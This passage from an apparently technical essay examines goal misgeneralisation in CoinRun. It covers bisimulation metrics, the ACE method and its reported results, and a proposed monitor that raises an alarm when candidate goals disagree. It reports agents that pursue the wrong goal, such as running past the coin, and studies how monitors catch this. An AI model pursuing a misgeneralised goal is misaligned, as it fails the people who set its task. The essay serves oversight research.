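where γ is the weight of the future. This version can miss the coin even with the correct reward. If the agent jumps over the coin and runs on, it gets the same reward as it would have without a coin, so the two screens are at distance 0. The metric hides exactly the opportunity that the agent ignores. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a different way of comparing rewards, which can separate some states that the policy-based version can't.

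Sparse or nearly constant rewards can also make early trajectories look so similar that a network wrongly treats different states as equivalent, according to *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). CoinRun's rewards are sparse because the game gives one only for the coin.

Rewards from levels where the coin is not at the end would show whether the goal is to get the coin or to reach the end. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that designers can train on such distinguishing levels once they have identified them, and that the reward there is reliable. They acknowledge that either assumption can fail, since there may be no distinguishing level available before deployment, or the designers may have specified the reward badly for rare situations. Collecting rewards during deployment instead means returning to cost-based detection, which can't detect a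 shift until failures occur.

### Several goals that fit the data

The remaining approach is to treat the training levels as ambiguous and keep more than one candidate goal. An ordinary ensemble isn't enough, because all its members may learn to run right, so the candidates have to be trained to differ. One method, DivDis, trains a network with several outputs that all fit the training labels, and penalises them when their predictions on unlabelled new data share information.

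Armstrong and colleagues applied the same general idea to CoinRun with an algorithm called ACE. It works in four steps:

1. The agent trains on ordinary levels, where it learns which situations bring a reward.
2. It explores 50 levels with relocated coins, moving mostly right, and records the first 50 time steps of each without receiving any reward.
3. ACE compares these recordings with the training data and produces two candidate reward functions, which turned out to correspond to reaching the end and getting the coin.
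4. A person looks at one typical high-scoring image for each candidate and picks the right one. The agent then trains for another 100,000 time steps on the chosen reward.

A "prudent" version skips the person and maximises the average of the two candidates. Armstrong and colleagues tested each agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins:

| Agent | Levels where it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Scripted agent that always moves right | 55.50% |
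| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after a person's choice | 71.70% |

An agent can get most of these coins in passing. The scripted agent got more than half of them without looking, so the ACE agent's 71.70% doesn't measure how often it sought the coin. Its gain of 12.57 percentage points over the ordinary agent is more informative, since both had learned to avoid enemies and lava. But the ACE agent also had extra practice on the new kind of level, and Armstrong and colleagues report no control agent that got the same practice while pursuing the end of the level.

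The agents' behaviour in particular levels is clearer evidence of seeking. In one level, the ordinary agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it, while the ACE agent turned back and got the coin. An agent that had only become better at running right would not have turned back. Such examples show that the ACE agent sometimes sought the coin, but not how often.

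Armstrong works for Aligned AI, which developed ACE, so the company is reporting on its own product. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't check how it arrived at exactly the right two candidates. The paper's title refers to "solving" goal misgeneralisation, but the best agent still missed 28% of the coins. The size of that shortfall is hard to judge because the paper doesn't include, for comparison, an agent trained from the start on randomly placed coins.

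### An alarm from rival goals

Armstrong and colleagues used the candidate goals to retrain the agent, but a monitor could also use them to raise an alarm. When the coin is at the end of the level, running right serves both goals. When it is on a ledge in the middle, an agent with one goal would jump up to it and an agent with the other would run past. The monitor could raise its alarm as soon as the coin on the ledge comes into view, whereas Trinh and colleagues' agent mostly asked for help only at the far wall.

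Not every disagreement matters, since jumping now or one step later may work equally well. The monitor should therefore measure what is at stake. Let π_g be a policy that is good at candidate goal g, and let V_g(π, s) be the reward that policy π would earn from state s if g were the true goal. A suitable alarm score is

A(s) = max over pairs g, h of [ V_g(π_g, s) − V_g(π_h, s) ]

On an ordinary level, both policies earn 10 under either goal, so the score is 0. With the coin on the ledge, if the coin is the true goal, running right earns 0 and seeking the coin earns 10, so the score is 10. Repainting the sky leaves the score at 0 as long as the policies and value estimates still work under the new colour. That condition is hard to meet, because a network's errors on unfamiliar screens could look like disagreements between goals.

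Like disagreement in Detectron, the score doesn't show which goal is right. Having a person choose between the candidate goals, as in ACE, would fix this, because the monitor could then compare the agent's behaviour with the chosen goal alone.

The alarm works only if the list of candidate goals includes the relevant alternative. If the list contains "reach the end" and "reach the wall", the monitor won't raise an alarm as the agent runs past the coin. Friedl and colleagues' argument also applies to the list, because the training levels can't show that a goal is missing from it.

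A rough list may still be enough, because the monitor doesn't need the exact goal. It needs only a candidate goal that conflicts with the agent's behavior in the relevant situations. For the relocated coin, "go to small yellow objects" would be close enough. ACE found its candidates by comparing old and new levels, without anyone naming the coin in advance, although it needed recordings of the new levels.

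The bird experiment by Yun and colleagues offers some indirect support. The AUROC was 0.959 when the list named all the relevant kinds of bird, 0.955 when it left out half of the names for the anomalous birds, and 0.943 when it named only birds of the kind seen in training. But even the shortest list specified the right attribute, kind of bird. Names also need to be more accurate when the distinctions are fine. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, approximate names for the unfamiliar objects helped far less than the correct ones.

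Making the list longer doesn't fully solve the problem either. "Run right unless the sky is green" fits every training level without a green sky, and so do countless other goals. If the monitor included them all, some pair would call for different actions on almost every new screen, and it would again raise an alarm for anything unfamiliar, so someone still has to judge which goals are plausible.
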